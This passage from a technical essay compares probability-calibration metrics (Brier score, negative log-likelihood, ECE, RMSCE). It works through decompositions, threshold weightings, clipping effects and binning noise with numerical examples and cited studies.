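| Refinement part of Brier | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0981 |
| NLL | 0.673 | 0.470 |

The bold forecaster rightly scores much better on both proper scores, because its forecasts separate wet days from dry ones much better. But when it gives a 0.99 chance of rain, ten days in 100 are dry, rather than the one in 100 that the forecast implies.

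In this case, the bold forecaster has better refinement under every proper score. Randomly reversing 37.5% of the bold forecasts, then replacing 0.99 with 0.60 and 0.01 with 0.40, would imitate the cautious ones. Bröcker proves that if one forecast can be used to imitate another in this way, its refinement is at least as good under every proper score. If neither can be used to imitate the other, the ranking may depend on the score.

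*Proper Calibeating* (2026) finds that for any bounded proper score, the calibration part is at most a constant times the RMSCE, so it shrinks towards zero as the RMSCE does. This bound doesn't cover NLL, which has no upper limit. The refinement parts of different proper scores, by contrast, need not rise and fall together.

Brier scores are even less reliable as a measure of calibration when compared across datasets. Hoessly simulated patients with known risks in samples of 1,000. Perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.168 in the "smoke" population and 0.054 in the "osteo" population. Adding 0.1 to every osteo prediction raised the median only to 0.064, so badly calibrated predictions for osteo scored far better than perfect predictions for smoke. Even within the osteo population, a single score couldn't reliably distinguish the two sets of predictions, because the middle 95%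 of scores ran from 0.045 to 0.065 for the perfect predictions and from 0.057 to 0.073 for the biased ones.

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) warns that a lower Brier score may come from higher resolution instead of better calibration. In its experiments on language models, however, Brier scores showed the same trends as ECE.

### The loss that recalibration would remove

The calibration part is the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the expected score. This identity follows directly from the split, and Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) build on it in *V-ECE*.

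Suppose a function $g$ replaces each confidence $c$ with a new value $g(c)$. Write $d(p, r)$ for the excess loss from stating $p$ when the true rate is $r$, which is $(p-r)^2$ for the Brier score and the KL divergence for NLL. The expected score after recalibration is then

$$E\,[d(g(C),\, r(C))] + \text{refinement},$$

where refinement is that of the original model and doesn't depend on $g$. The first term is zero if $g(c) = r(c)$, that is, if the function replaces each confidence with its true rate. No other function can do better. The best recalibration therefore leaves exactly the refinement part, and the drop in the score is the calibration part.

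In the 100-prediction example, this means replacing 0.95 with 0.90, 0.70 with 0.75 and 0.55 with 0.30. The Brier score improves by 5.7%, from 0.1495 to 0.141, and the NLL by 5.4%, from 0.474 to 0.449.

Recalibrating the bold forecaster by replacing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.01 with 0.10 lowers the Brier score from 0.0981 to 0.09 (8%), the NLL from 0.470 to 0.325 (31%), and the ECE to zero. Recalibration cannot improve the cautious forecaster's predictions because they already equal the true rates. If recalibration is possible, the bold forecaster's higher original ECE is no reason to prefer the cautious one.

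In practice $r(c)$ is unknown, so a recalibration function $g$ has to be fitted to data. An imperfect $g$ removes less than the full calibration part, and the shortfall is the average of $d(g(C), r(C))$. Ferrer and Ramos define calibration loss as the drop in a proper score that a fitted function achieves, preferably with the function trained on data outside the test set. If the function is poor, this metric understates the miscalibration, but it still measures how much that function improves the score. Berta and colleagues also use the identity to estimate calibration error.

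### Why ECE is not part of any proper score

The calibration part of the Brier score is RMSCE², and the calibration part of NLL is the average KL divergence. Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper score has ECE as its calibration part.

Let $H(r)$ be the lowest expected score possible when the true rate is $r$. For the Brier score, $H(r) = r(1-r)$, whose graph is an arch. If a forecaster always states $c$, the expected score is $r$ times the penalty when the event happens plus $(1-r)$ times the penalty when it doesn't, which is a straight line in $r$. This line touches the curve $H$ at $r = c$ and, because the score is proper, never goes below it. The excess loss $d(c, r)$ is the vertical distance between the line and the curve at $r$.

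For the calibration part to equal ECE, this distance would have to be $|r - c|$. Adding the distances at $r = c + t$ and $r = c - t$, for some small $t$, would then give

$$2H(c) - H(c+t) - H(c-t) = 2t.$$

Dividing by $t$ gives 2, however small $t$ is. $H$ must therefore have a sharp corner at $c$, because where $H$ is smooth the ratio shrinks to zero as $t$ does. (For the Brier score, the left side is $2t^2$, so the ratio is $2t$.) A model may state any probability, so $H$ would need a corner at every point. This is impossible because $H$ is concave (it never curves upwards), and a concave function is smooth almost everywhere.

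Ferrer and Ramos reach the same conclusion from a different property. If a forecaster must give one fixed probability to several groups with different true rates, the average rate is an optimal choice under every proper score. The median rate instead minimises the average absolute distance. If three equally large groups have true rates of 0, 0 and 0.9, forecasting the average rate of 0.3 gives an average absolute distance of 0.4. Forecasting 0 reduces that distance to 0.3, even though the event happens in 30% of cases.

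Subtracting ECE from a Brier score or an NLL therefore gives a meaningless number, and a lower ECE doesn't imply a smaller calibration part. In the earlier comparison, model B had half the ECE of model A but five times the squared RMSCE, so A would have the better Brier score if the two models had equal refinement.

Berta and colleagues avoid the restriction by using a different proper score for each stated probability, with the corner of $H$ at that probability. ECE then equals the loss that the best recalibration would remove under these scores.

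### What recalibration can't fix

A high refinement part may mean that the outcomes are hard to predict, or that the model has ignored useful information. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, separate these causes by splitting the refinement part into irreducible loss and grouping loss. Irreducible loss is the loss that would remain if a model made the best possible use of the input features. Grouping loss arises when a model gives the same score to cases with different true probabilities.

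They illustrate this with eight cases and two models. Both models give the first four cases a probability of 0.9, and three of the four are positive. Two of these four were certain to be positive and the other two had a true probability of 0.5, but neither model uses the feature that distinguishes the two pairs. The remaining four cases each have a true probability of 0.5, and two of them are positive. Model 1 gives them 0.3 and model 2 gives them 0.4. The table shows the results, with the Brier figures halved to match the scale used here.

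| Part | Model 1, Brier | Model 2, Brier | Model 1, NLL | Model 2, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| Grouping | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Irreducible | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Total | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.717 | 0.684 |

Perfect recalibration would change the 0.9 to 0.75 and the 0.3 or 0.4 to 0.5. This removes the calibration part and makes the two models identical. Recalibration can't separate the two certain cases from the two uncertain ones, because all four have the same score. A model has to use the missing feature to separate them.

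Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, give an extreme example. Half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and the features distinguish the two groups, but the model always predicts 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, so its Brier score of 0.25 is entirely refinement. Of this, 0.16 is grouping loss, which a better model could remove, and 0.09 is irreducible. A reliability diagram would show a single point on the diagonal. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) argues for this reason that work on calibration must not neglect grouping loss.

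Grouping loss is difficult to measure because it requires the true probability for each set of features, which is unknown in real data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a powerful reference model as a stand-in. Irreducible loss also depends on which features are available. For example, adding a new blood test to a diagnostic model could make some of this loss avoidable.

Kull and Flach also split the calibration part, separating out the loss that arises when a model's average prediction differs from the overall rate. This loss can be corrected without knowing any individual outcomes. Model 1's predictions average 0.6, but 62.5% of the cases are positive. Adding 0.025 to every prediction fixes the average and lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.249. But it raises the NLL from 0.717 to 0.732, mainly because it increases the model's confidence in a case it gets wrong. Kull and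 Flach's correction for NLL therefore multiplies the probabilities instead of adding to them.

### Whether a total score is enough

Ferrer and Ramos argue that proper scores should be the main measure of a model's probabilities, and that calibration metrics should be used only to diagnose problems during development. They point out that papers reporting ECE usually report accuracy too, which leaves no clear winner when one model has the lower ECE and the other has the higher accuracy. A proper score avoids this problem by comparing the models on a single number. In their view, calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful. The bold forecaster is miscalibrated but much more useful than the cautious one, and the base-rate model is calibrated but useless.

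*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) expresses proper scores for two-outcome events as weighted averages of the losses from decisions made at each possible probability threshold. When all thresholds have equal weight, the average is half the Brier score, so a model with a lower Brier score has a lower average loss across thresholds.

The main objection is that a total score doesn't show whether people can take the probabilities at face value. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) states that the Brier score can only be used to compare models' calibration, not to measure it in absolute terms, because it combines calibration and discrimination (how well the model separates the classes) in one number. Even that comparison can be wrong, as the example of the two rain forecasters shows. Gruber (2025),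 in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, warns that poor calibration can lead people to misinterpret even a highly accurate model and make decisions without properly understanding the risk.

A third forecaster says 0.89 on the days when the bold forecaster says 0.99, and 0.11 on the rest. If this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 89% and 11% of those days respectively, and the Brier score is 0.0979, almost the same as the bold forecaster's 0.0981. But an event organiser who cancels whenever the chance of rain is above 5% would make the right choice with the third forecaster, and would wrongly go ahead when the bold forecaster says 0.01 and the real chance is 10%.

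Ferrer and Ramos could answer that an organiser with a known threshold should compare the costs at that threshold, since the cost at a fixed threshold is also a proper score. That works if the evaluator knows how people will use the probabilities, but a published model may have many users with different thresholds, and some will just read the probability and form a judgement.

Ferrer and Ramos have the stronger argument about how to choose between models. If recalibration is possible, the fair comparison is between the models' proper scores after recalibration, and a low ECE beforehand matters little. But they go too far in claiming that reporting calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. A user who can't alter the bold forecaster's model can still learn from a reliability diagram that a forecast of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90, and act on the corrected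 figure. The Brier score and NLL alone don't provide this correction.

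## Mathematical results on squared and logarithmic penalties

The Brier score and NLL are both strictly proper, so forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score under each. They penalise other forecasts by different amounts, and the difference is modest in the middle of the probability range but very large near 0 and 1, where many classifiers make most of their predictions.

### Wrong answers at high confidence

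A wrong answer at confidence $c$ adds $c^2$ to the Brier sum and $-\ln(1-c)$ to the NLL sum.

| Confidence | Brier if wrong | NLL if wrong | Brier if right | NLL if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 9.21 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases its Brier penalty by 2% and doubles its NLL penalty. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1. The NLL penalty grows by $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ each time the probability assigned to the correct answer falls by a factor of ten, and it has no upper limit.

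This affects how accurate a model has to be before higher confidence improves its expected score. Suppose a model can output a confidence of only 0.99 or 0.9999. Under the Brier score, 0.9999 is better if the model's accuracy is above 0.99495, the midpoint. Under NLL, its accuracy has to be above 0.9978. A model that is right 99.6% of the time therefore gets a better expected Brier score with 0.9999 and a better expected NLL with 0.99.

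### The same gap in two places

Suppose one forecast is 0.50 when the true rate is 0.51, and another is 0.999 when the true rate is 0.989. Both gaps are 0.01, so both add 0.0001 to the calibration part of the Brier score. The KL divergence, which is the calibration part of NLL, is about 0.0002 for the first and 0.016 for the second, roughly 80 times as much.

The reason is in the slope of the expected penalty. For a true rate $r$ and a forecast $c$, the expected Brier score changes with $c$ at the rate $2(c-r)$, and the expected NLL at the rate $(c-r)/(c(1-c))$. Adding up these slopes from $r$ to $c$ gives the excess loss from stating $c$:

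$$(c-r)^2 = \int_r^c 2(t-r)\,dt, \qquad \text{KL} = \int_r^c \frac{t-r}{t(1-t)}\,dt.$$

If the gap is small, $t(1-t)$ hardly changes between $r$ and $c$, so it can be treated as a constant $p(1-p)$. The rest of the second integral is half the squared gap, which gives

$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{\text{gap}^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For negative log-likelihood, the multiplier on the squared gap is 2 at $p = 0.5$, about 5.6 at 0.9, 51 at 0.99 and 501 at 0.999. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an analysis of prediction tournaments, similarly shows that the expected penalty under any smooth proper score is approximately half the squared gap times a second derivative. For the Brier score, that derivative is 2 everywhere.

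The approximation is accurate only when the gap is small compared with the forecast's distance from 0 or 1. In the 100-prediction example, the group at 0.70 had an observed rate of 0.75. For this group, the approximation gives 0.0060 with $p = 0.70$ and 0.0067 with $p = 0.75$, and the exact value is 0.0062. For the forecast of 0.999, the gap is ten times the distance from 1. The approximation gives 0.050 or 0.0046, depending on which probability is used for $p$, and the exact value is 0.016.

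NLL also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size differently. If the true rate is 0.989, a forecast of 0.999 adds 0.016 to the expected NLL, while a forecast of 0.979 adds only 0.003. The squared penalty is the same for both.

### Pinsker's inequality

The product $t(1-t)$ is never larger than 1/4, so the second integral is at least $4 \times \text{gap}^2/2$. This gives Pinsker's inequality for events with two outcomes:

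$$\text{KL} \geq 2\,\text{gap}^2.$$

The calibration part of NLL, averaged over all predictions, is at least $2 \times \text{RMSCE}^2$. If it is small, RMSCE must also be small, and so must ECE, which never exceeds RMSCE. In the 100-prediction example, the calibration part of NLL was 0.0255, so RMSCE could be at most $\sqrt{0.0255/2} = 0.113$, and its actual value was 0.092. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (2025) uses a weaker version of this inequality, without the factor of 2, to show that calibration measured by KL divergence is a stricter requirement than calibration measured by squared error.

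The guarantee is much stronger when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined Pinsker's inequality for this case. If the forecast and the true rate are both below 0.01, the KL divergence is at least 50 times the squared gap between them. By symmetry, the same holds if both are above 0.99.

A small RMSCE does not guarantee that the calibration part of NLL is small. A model that always assigns probability 1 to its predicted class and is wrong once in 1,000 predictions has an RMSCE of 0.001 and an infinite NLL. If the probability were $1 - 10^{-10}$ instead, the squared gap would be about 0.000001 and the KL divergence 0.015. RMSCE bounds the calibration part of NLL only when forecasts stay away from 0 and 1. If they all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the calibration part is at most $\text{RMSCE}^2/(\delta(1-\delta))$,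 or 101 times the squared RMSCE for $\delta = 0.01$.

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* describes the average gap as a linear approximation to the KL divergence for small deviations. This is misleading, because halving a small gap cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter of its value.

### Better on four metrics and worse on NLL

Suppose two models are each right 99% of the time. One always states a confidence of 0.9999 and the other always states 0.95.

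| Metric | States 0.9999 | States 0.95 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, RMSCE and MCE | 0.0099 | 0.0400 | 0.9999 |
| Brier score | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.9999 |
| NLL | 0.092 | 0.081 | 0.95 |
| Calibration part of NLL | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Refinement part of NLL | 0.056 | 0.056 | equal |

The 0.9999 model is about four times closer to the true rate than the 0.95 model, but it is overconfident, so its errors incur large penalties. In 1,000 predictions, its ten errors add 92.1 to an NLL sum of 92.2. The 0.95 model's ten errors add only 30.0, and its 990 correct answers add 50.8 because it is underconfident, for a sum of about 81.

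The two scores give these opposite rankings whenever the models' shared accuracy is between about 97.5% and 99.2%. Below that range the 0.95 model is better on both scores, and above it the 0.9999 model is better on both.

Chance can also easily reverse the NLL ranking. The 0.95 model has the better NLL only if there are at least nine errors in 1,000 predictions. Even if the true accuracy is exactly 99%, about a third of test sets of that size would contain eight or fewer errors and reverse the ranking. The Brier ranking would reverse only with at least 26 errors, which would almost never happen at that accuracy.

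Perfect recalibration would change both confidences to 0.99 and make the models identical, so the disagreement is only about which kind of miscalibration is worse.

### Scores as sums over decision thresholds

Suppose a person acts on a prediction only if its probability is above a threshold $t$. The loss is $t$ if they act and the event doesn't happen, and $1-t$ if they don't act and it does. With these losses, $t$ is the right threshold for someone who knows the true probability.

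A proper score for two outcomes adds up these costs over all thresholds, with a weight for each. The weights are 2 for the Brier score and $1/(t(1-t))$ for NLL. If the event happens after a forecast of $c$, everyone with a threshold above $c$ has wrongly failed to act, and the weighted costs add up to

$$\int_c^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-c)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_c^1 \frac{1-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt = -\ln c.$$

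The table gives the total weight on four ranges of thresholds.

| Thresholds | Weight in Brier | Weight in NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.018 | 2.31 |
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 0.0018 | 2.30 |

The Brier score places only 2% of its weight for decision thresholds between 0.5 and 1 on decisions that require at least 99% certainty. NLL places nearly the same weight on thresholds between 0.99 and 0.999 as on those between 0.9 and 0.99. This pattern continues with each additional nine, so the total weight is infinite.

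The two models with 99% accuracy lead different people to wrong decisions. Someone whose threshold for acting is between 0.95 and 0.99 should act, but the 0.95 model's confidence is too low. The 0.9999 model leads people with thresholds between 0.99 and 0.9999 to act when they shouldn't. For example, a firm that processes claims without human review only if at least 99.9% are right would accept all of the 0.9999 model's predictions and get ten times its permitted error rate. The first range is about four times as wide, so the 0.95 model has the worse Brier score. NLL puts so much more weight on the second range that the 0.9999 model has the worse NLL.

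*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining several forecasts, checked the logarithmic weights numerically in a betting game. The sum of threshold losses under those weights matched each method's shortfall from the ideal bettor to four decimal places. For a simple average of the forecasts in one setting, the weighted sum and the shortfall were both 0.0891 bits per round.

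The large weights near 0 and 1 can also make NLL harder to estimate. The method in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* checks only whether each hidden probability is above one randomly chosen threshold. With thresholds drawn evenly between 0 and 1, this adds a variance of at most 1/3 per prediction to the Brier estimate. For NLL, the added variance is 78 when an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, and about 9,900 after a forecast of 0.0001. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the average added variance for NLL is at most 1, so the high variance comes from confident errors.

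### The case for the logarithmic score

NLL depends only on the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. With three or more classes, the Brier score also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. A forecast of (0.50, 0.50, 0) has a Brier score of 0.50, while (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) has a better score of 0.454, despite assigning less probability to the correct class. The first forecast has the better NLL, at 0.693 against 0.799. With more than two classes, the logarithmic score and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper scores that depend only on the probability assigned to the correct class.

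The Brier score's sensitivity to how probability is spread across the wrong classes may be an advantage, depending on the use. For example, it may be welcome if putting half the probability on one particular wrong diagnosis would lead to the wrong treatment.

NLL divided by $\ln 2$ is the average number of bits needed to record each outcome with a code built from the model's probabilities. Recording 1,000 outcomes would take 133 bits with a code based on the 0.9999 model, 116 with one based on the 0.95 model, and 81 with one based on the true rate.

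The difference between two models' NLL sums is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole set of outcomes. In this example the difference is 11.5, so the 0.95 model gave the observed outcomes about 95,000 times as much probability as the 0.9999 model. The model that gave the observed outcomes the higher probability always has the lower NLL, but it can have the worse Brier score, as the 0.95 model does here.

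A third argument is that false certainty deserves a heavy penalty. Lane gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.001 to events with a 1% chance of happening. This error raises the expected Brier score by 0.8%, from 0.0099 to 0.00998, and the expected NLL by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070. If these events are disasters, NLL is far more likely than the Brier score to reveal the problem.

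Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, note that the logarithmic score matches the interests of a "Kelly bettor", someone whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their wealth. Such a bettor divides their money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. If they put nothing on the outcome that happens, they lose everything and cannot win it back.

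### The case for the Brier score

Each squared error is at most 1, so a single case can change the Brier score over $n$ predictions by at most $1/n$. Suppose one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999999 in each of 500 cases, while another gives it 0.99. The first model is better on both scores. If one of the 500 labels is wrong, the first model's NLL becomes 0.0276 and the second's 0.0192, which reverses their ranking. Their Brier scores become 0.00200 and 0.00206, so the first model still ranks higher. One wrong label could reverse a Brier ranking only if the two scores were very close.

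*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that when labels are wrong at a constant rate, forecasters can get a better logarithmic score by keeping their probabilities away from 0 and 1 than by reporting the true ones. Suppose 1% of labels are flipped at random. An event with a true probability of 0.9999 is then recorded as happening 98.99% of the time, so the best forecast under any strictly proper score is 0.9899. Reporting 0.9999 instead raises NLL by 0.037 on average but the Brier score by only 0.0001, so the Brier score gives a much weaker incentive to misreport.

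Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, proves that four desirable properties single out the quadratic score, apart from a change of scale. The Brier score is a version of this score. One of the properties, neutrality, requires the loss from stating $p$ when the truth is $q$ to equal the loss from stating $q$ when the truth is $p$. The squared gap satisfies this, but the KL divergence doesn't. For example, stating 0.999 when the true rate is 0.989 raises the expected NLL by 0.016, while stating 0.989 when the true rate is 0.999 raises it by 0.008.

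Selten's proof is decisive only for people who accept neutrality. Someone who thinks overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence has a reason to reject neutrality. Selten's other objection to the logarithmic score, as Merkle and Steyvers report it, is that a forecaster who wrongly states a probability of 0 or 1 even once can never recover. That accurately describes what happens to a Kelly bettor, but the penalty is hard to justify when the cause was a typing error in the labels.

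Given the threshold weights, NLL is the better match if people will act on differences between 99% and 99.99% certainty and the labels are accurate enough to test such claims. Labels with a 1% error rate are not accurate enough, and much of the NLL of a highly accurate and confident model would come from label errors.

### Infinite scores and clipping

NLL is infinite if any observed outcome was given a probability of zero. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) therefore restricts its results on logarithmic scores to forecasts that give every class a nonzero probability, and leaves open whether they extend to exact zeros. Exact zeros occur in practice because single-precision arithmetic rounds any number within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 to exactly 1, people and language models sometimes answer "100%", and some recalibration methods produce zeros that make NLL infinite even as the Brier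 score improves.

The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself. The largest possible penalty is then 6.9 for a floor of 0.001, 16.1 for $10^{-7}$ and 34.5 for $10^{-15}$. The choice of floor can change which model has the lower NLL. If an evaluator clips confidences to at most 0.999, the NLL of the 0.9999 model falls from 0.092 to 0.070, below the 0.95 model's 0.081. Any floor above about 0.0003 reverses the ranking in this way. An NLL from a model that makes very confident predictions is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the floor.

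Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaBet* that clipping probabilities at a floor can also stop the logarithmic score from being proper. Suppose the floor is 0.001 and applies only to the probability of the outcome that happened. A forecaster who claims certainty then gets a penalty of 0 when right and 6.9 when wrong. If the true probability is 0.9985, the expected penalty is 0.0104 for claiming certainty and 0.0113 for reporting 0.9985. With this floor, claiming certainty gives the best expected score whenever the true probability is above about 0.9973.

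Clipping the whole forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it removes this incentive. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.9991 and 0.999999 are scored the same. The Brier score does not need a floor on the forecast probabilities.

### Disagreements that recalibration can't remove

The models that stated 0.9999 and 0.95 differed only in calibration. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood can also rank two perfectly calibrated models in opposite order. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. One model gives half of the 100 events a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The second gives 70 events a probability of 0.5 and correctly predicts the other 30 with certainty.

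| | 0.2 or 0.8 on every event | 0.5 on 70, certain on 30 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| NLL | 0.500 | 0.485 |

The first model has the better Brier score and the second has the better NLL. Recalibration can't change either model, because their forecasts already equal the true rates. The rankings differ because the two scores weigh refinement differently, in this case moderate information about every event against complete information about some events and none about the rest.

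*Proper Calibeating* gives a similar example with ten events and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the probability vector. One forecaster always says 0.2 or 0.8. Another says 0.5 six times and is certain and correct four times. Both are perfectly calibrated. On the Brier score's original scale from 0 to 2, the second forecaster does better, with a loss of 0.30 against 0.32. With the spherical score expressed as a loss, the first does better, with 0.1754 against 0.1757. The spherical score is bounded, so boundedness doesn't guarantee that the refinement parts of two scores rank forecasters the same way.

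The calibration parts of proper scores are more closely linked, because for every bounded proper score the calibration part is at most a constant times RMSCE, measured here over the full probability vector. The paper also proves a tighter bound, a constant times RMSCE², for scores whose penalties change only gradually with the forecast. An RMSCE of 0.01 then limits the calibration part to a constant times 0.0001, rather than a constant times 0.01.

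The loss at a single decision threshold satisfies only the weaker bound, because a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the decision. If the threshold is 0.50, the true rate is 0.49 and the forecast is 0.501, the person wrongly acts and loses 0.01 on average. That loss is nearly as large as the gap of 0.011 between the forecast and the true rate, and far larger than the square of the gap.

### Rankings of forecasters

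The worked examples prove that reversals are possible, but how often they happen depends on the forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers quote a claim from 1970 that different proper scores give essentially the same rankings. They report that *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) found highly correlated rankings under the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores, although some individuals moved many places, mostly when there were more than two possible outcomes.

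Merkle and Steyvers found much less agreement between the Brier and logarithmic scores when they compared forecasts of world events from a public website. They selected ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. The rank correlation between the two scores, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was only 0.15. One forecaster ranked third by Brier score and last by logarithmic score, because they often gave extreme probabilities and some of these were wrong. Four others differed by four places between the two rankings. Leaving out the extreme forecaster raises the correlation to only 0.38, so that person explains only part of the disagreement. But ten people and 21 questions are too few to show how often the two scores disagree in general.

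They also varied the threshold weights, using a family of scores with weight $t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives the Brier score, apart from scale, and $\alpha = \beta = 0$ gives the logarithmic score. With $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 3$, which emphasises high probabilities, the top forecaster was one who had ranked sixth under the Brier score.

A larger comparison covered 624 people who had each answered at least eight questions. Under the Brier score, the average forecast beat 519 of them (83%). Under a score that emphasised low probabilities ($\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 3.45$), it beat only 333 (53%). The events were mostly changes to the status quo, and the average forecast tended to give them too little probability. For scores that treat high and low probabilities alike, including the Brier and logarithmic scores, the share stayed just above 80%. Choosing between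 the Brier and logarithmic scores therefore made very little difference to this comparison, although it greatly affected the ranking of ten individuals.

The choice of score can also affect what a model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using a different proper score as the reward in each run. They tested the trained models on 965 new questions. They clipped probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the largest logarithmic penalty was 6.9.

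| Training score | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 |
| Weights concentrated near 0.5 | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 |

Training on each of the two standard scores gave the best result on that score, but the differences were small, and the main comparison used only one training run per score. Training on either score improved the model by far more than the difference between the two. The score that concentrates its weight near 0.5 produced the weakest of the five trained models on Brier score, NLL and ECE. It is also strictly proper, but it gives little reward for accurate probabilities near 0 or 1, and only 28.5% of the events in the test set happened.

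## Tests where the true calibration error is known

The results so far treat the true rate at each confidence as known. An evaluator with a test set has to estimate it, and the estimation error can be larger than the difference between two models. Researchers measure this error with simulations in which they choose the true rates, generate outcomes from them, and compare each estimate of ECE or RMSCE with the correct value.

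### Why the Brier score and NLL are easier to estimate

Each test case has its own Brier and NLL penalties, and their averages over the test set estimate the population scores. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 cases a confidence of 0.8. Each correct answer adds 0.04 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.64, so the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The number of test cases affects the random error but not this expected value. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.0076 for the Brier score and 0.018 for the NLL, whose expected value is 0.500.

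Evaluators can't measure a calibration gap from a single case. A model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so its true ECE is zero. Using each outcome in place of the true rate would give a gap of 0.2 for each correct answer and 0.8 for each wrong one, and an ECE of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Evaluators group cases into bins to avoid this, but binning introduces its own errors.

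### Gaps that cancel within a bin

For any fixed set of bins and any model whose predictions range continuously from 0 to 1, Kumar and colleagues construct a population in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. The model underestimates the true rate for about half the cases in a bin and overestimates it for the rest, so these errors cancel when averaged.

Suppose a model gives every case a different probability between 0.50 and 0.51, with an average of 0.505. 50.5% of the cases are certain to be positive and the rest negative, with the two kinds mixed evenly across the range. Every prediction is off by about 0.5. But if all the cases fall in one bin, its average prediction and observed rate are both 0.505, so the binned ECE, RMSCE and MCE are all zero.

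Kumar and colleagues also tested a real network. They recalibrated an image classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured its RMSCE on 25,000 held-out images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. This suggests that the 15-bin estimate missed much of the error. However, smaller bins also add noise, which raises the estimate unless the evaluator corrects for it. The number of bins can also change which of two real networks appears better calibrated.

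### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Suppose an evaluator divides the 1,000 cases near 0.8 into 15 equal-count bins of about 67. The model is still perfectly calibrated, so every true gap is zero. But each bin's observed rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/67} = 0.049$, and any deviation from 0.8, up or down, counts as a gap.

The average size of a normally distributed deviation is 0.80 standard errors, so the expected ECE is about 0.04. The root mean square deviation is one standard error, so RMSCE is about 0.05. The largest of 15 such deviations averages about 2.1 standard errors, so MCE is about 0.10. All three errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases.

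| Test cases | ECE | RMSCE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

More bins make the problem worse. With $B$ equal-count bins and $n$ cases near confidence $c$, the expected RMSCE of a perfectly calibrated model is about $\sqrt{B\,c(1-c)/n}$, and its ECE is about 0.8 times as large. With 100 bins of ten cases each, the ECE in this example would be about 0.10. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate that a perfectly calibrated model has an expected squared RMSCE of about $B/(6n)$ when predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the bins have equal width. For 15 bins and 1,000 cases, this is 0.0025, which again gives an RMSCE of 0.05.

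The noise also depends on the model, so it can distort comparisons on a single test set. A perfectly calibrated model that gave all 1,000 cases a confidence of 0.99 would have an expected ECE of only about 0.010. The model at 0.8 would appear to have four times the calibration error, although both are perfectly calibrated.

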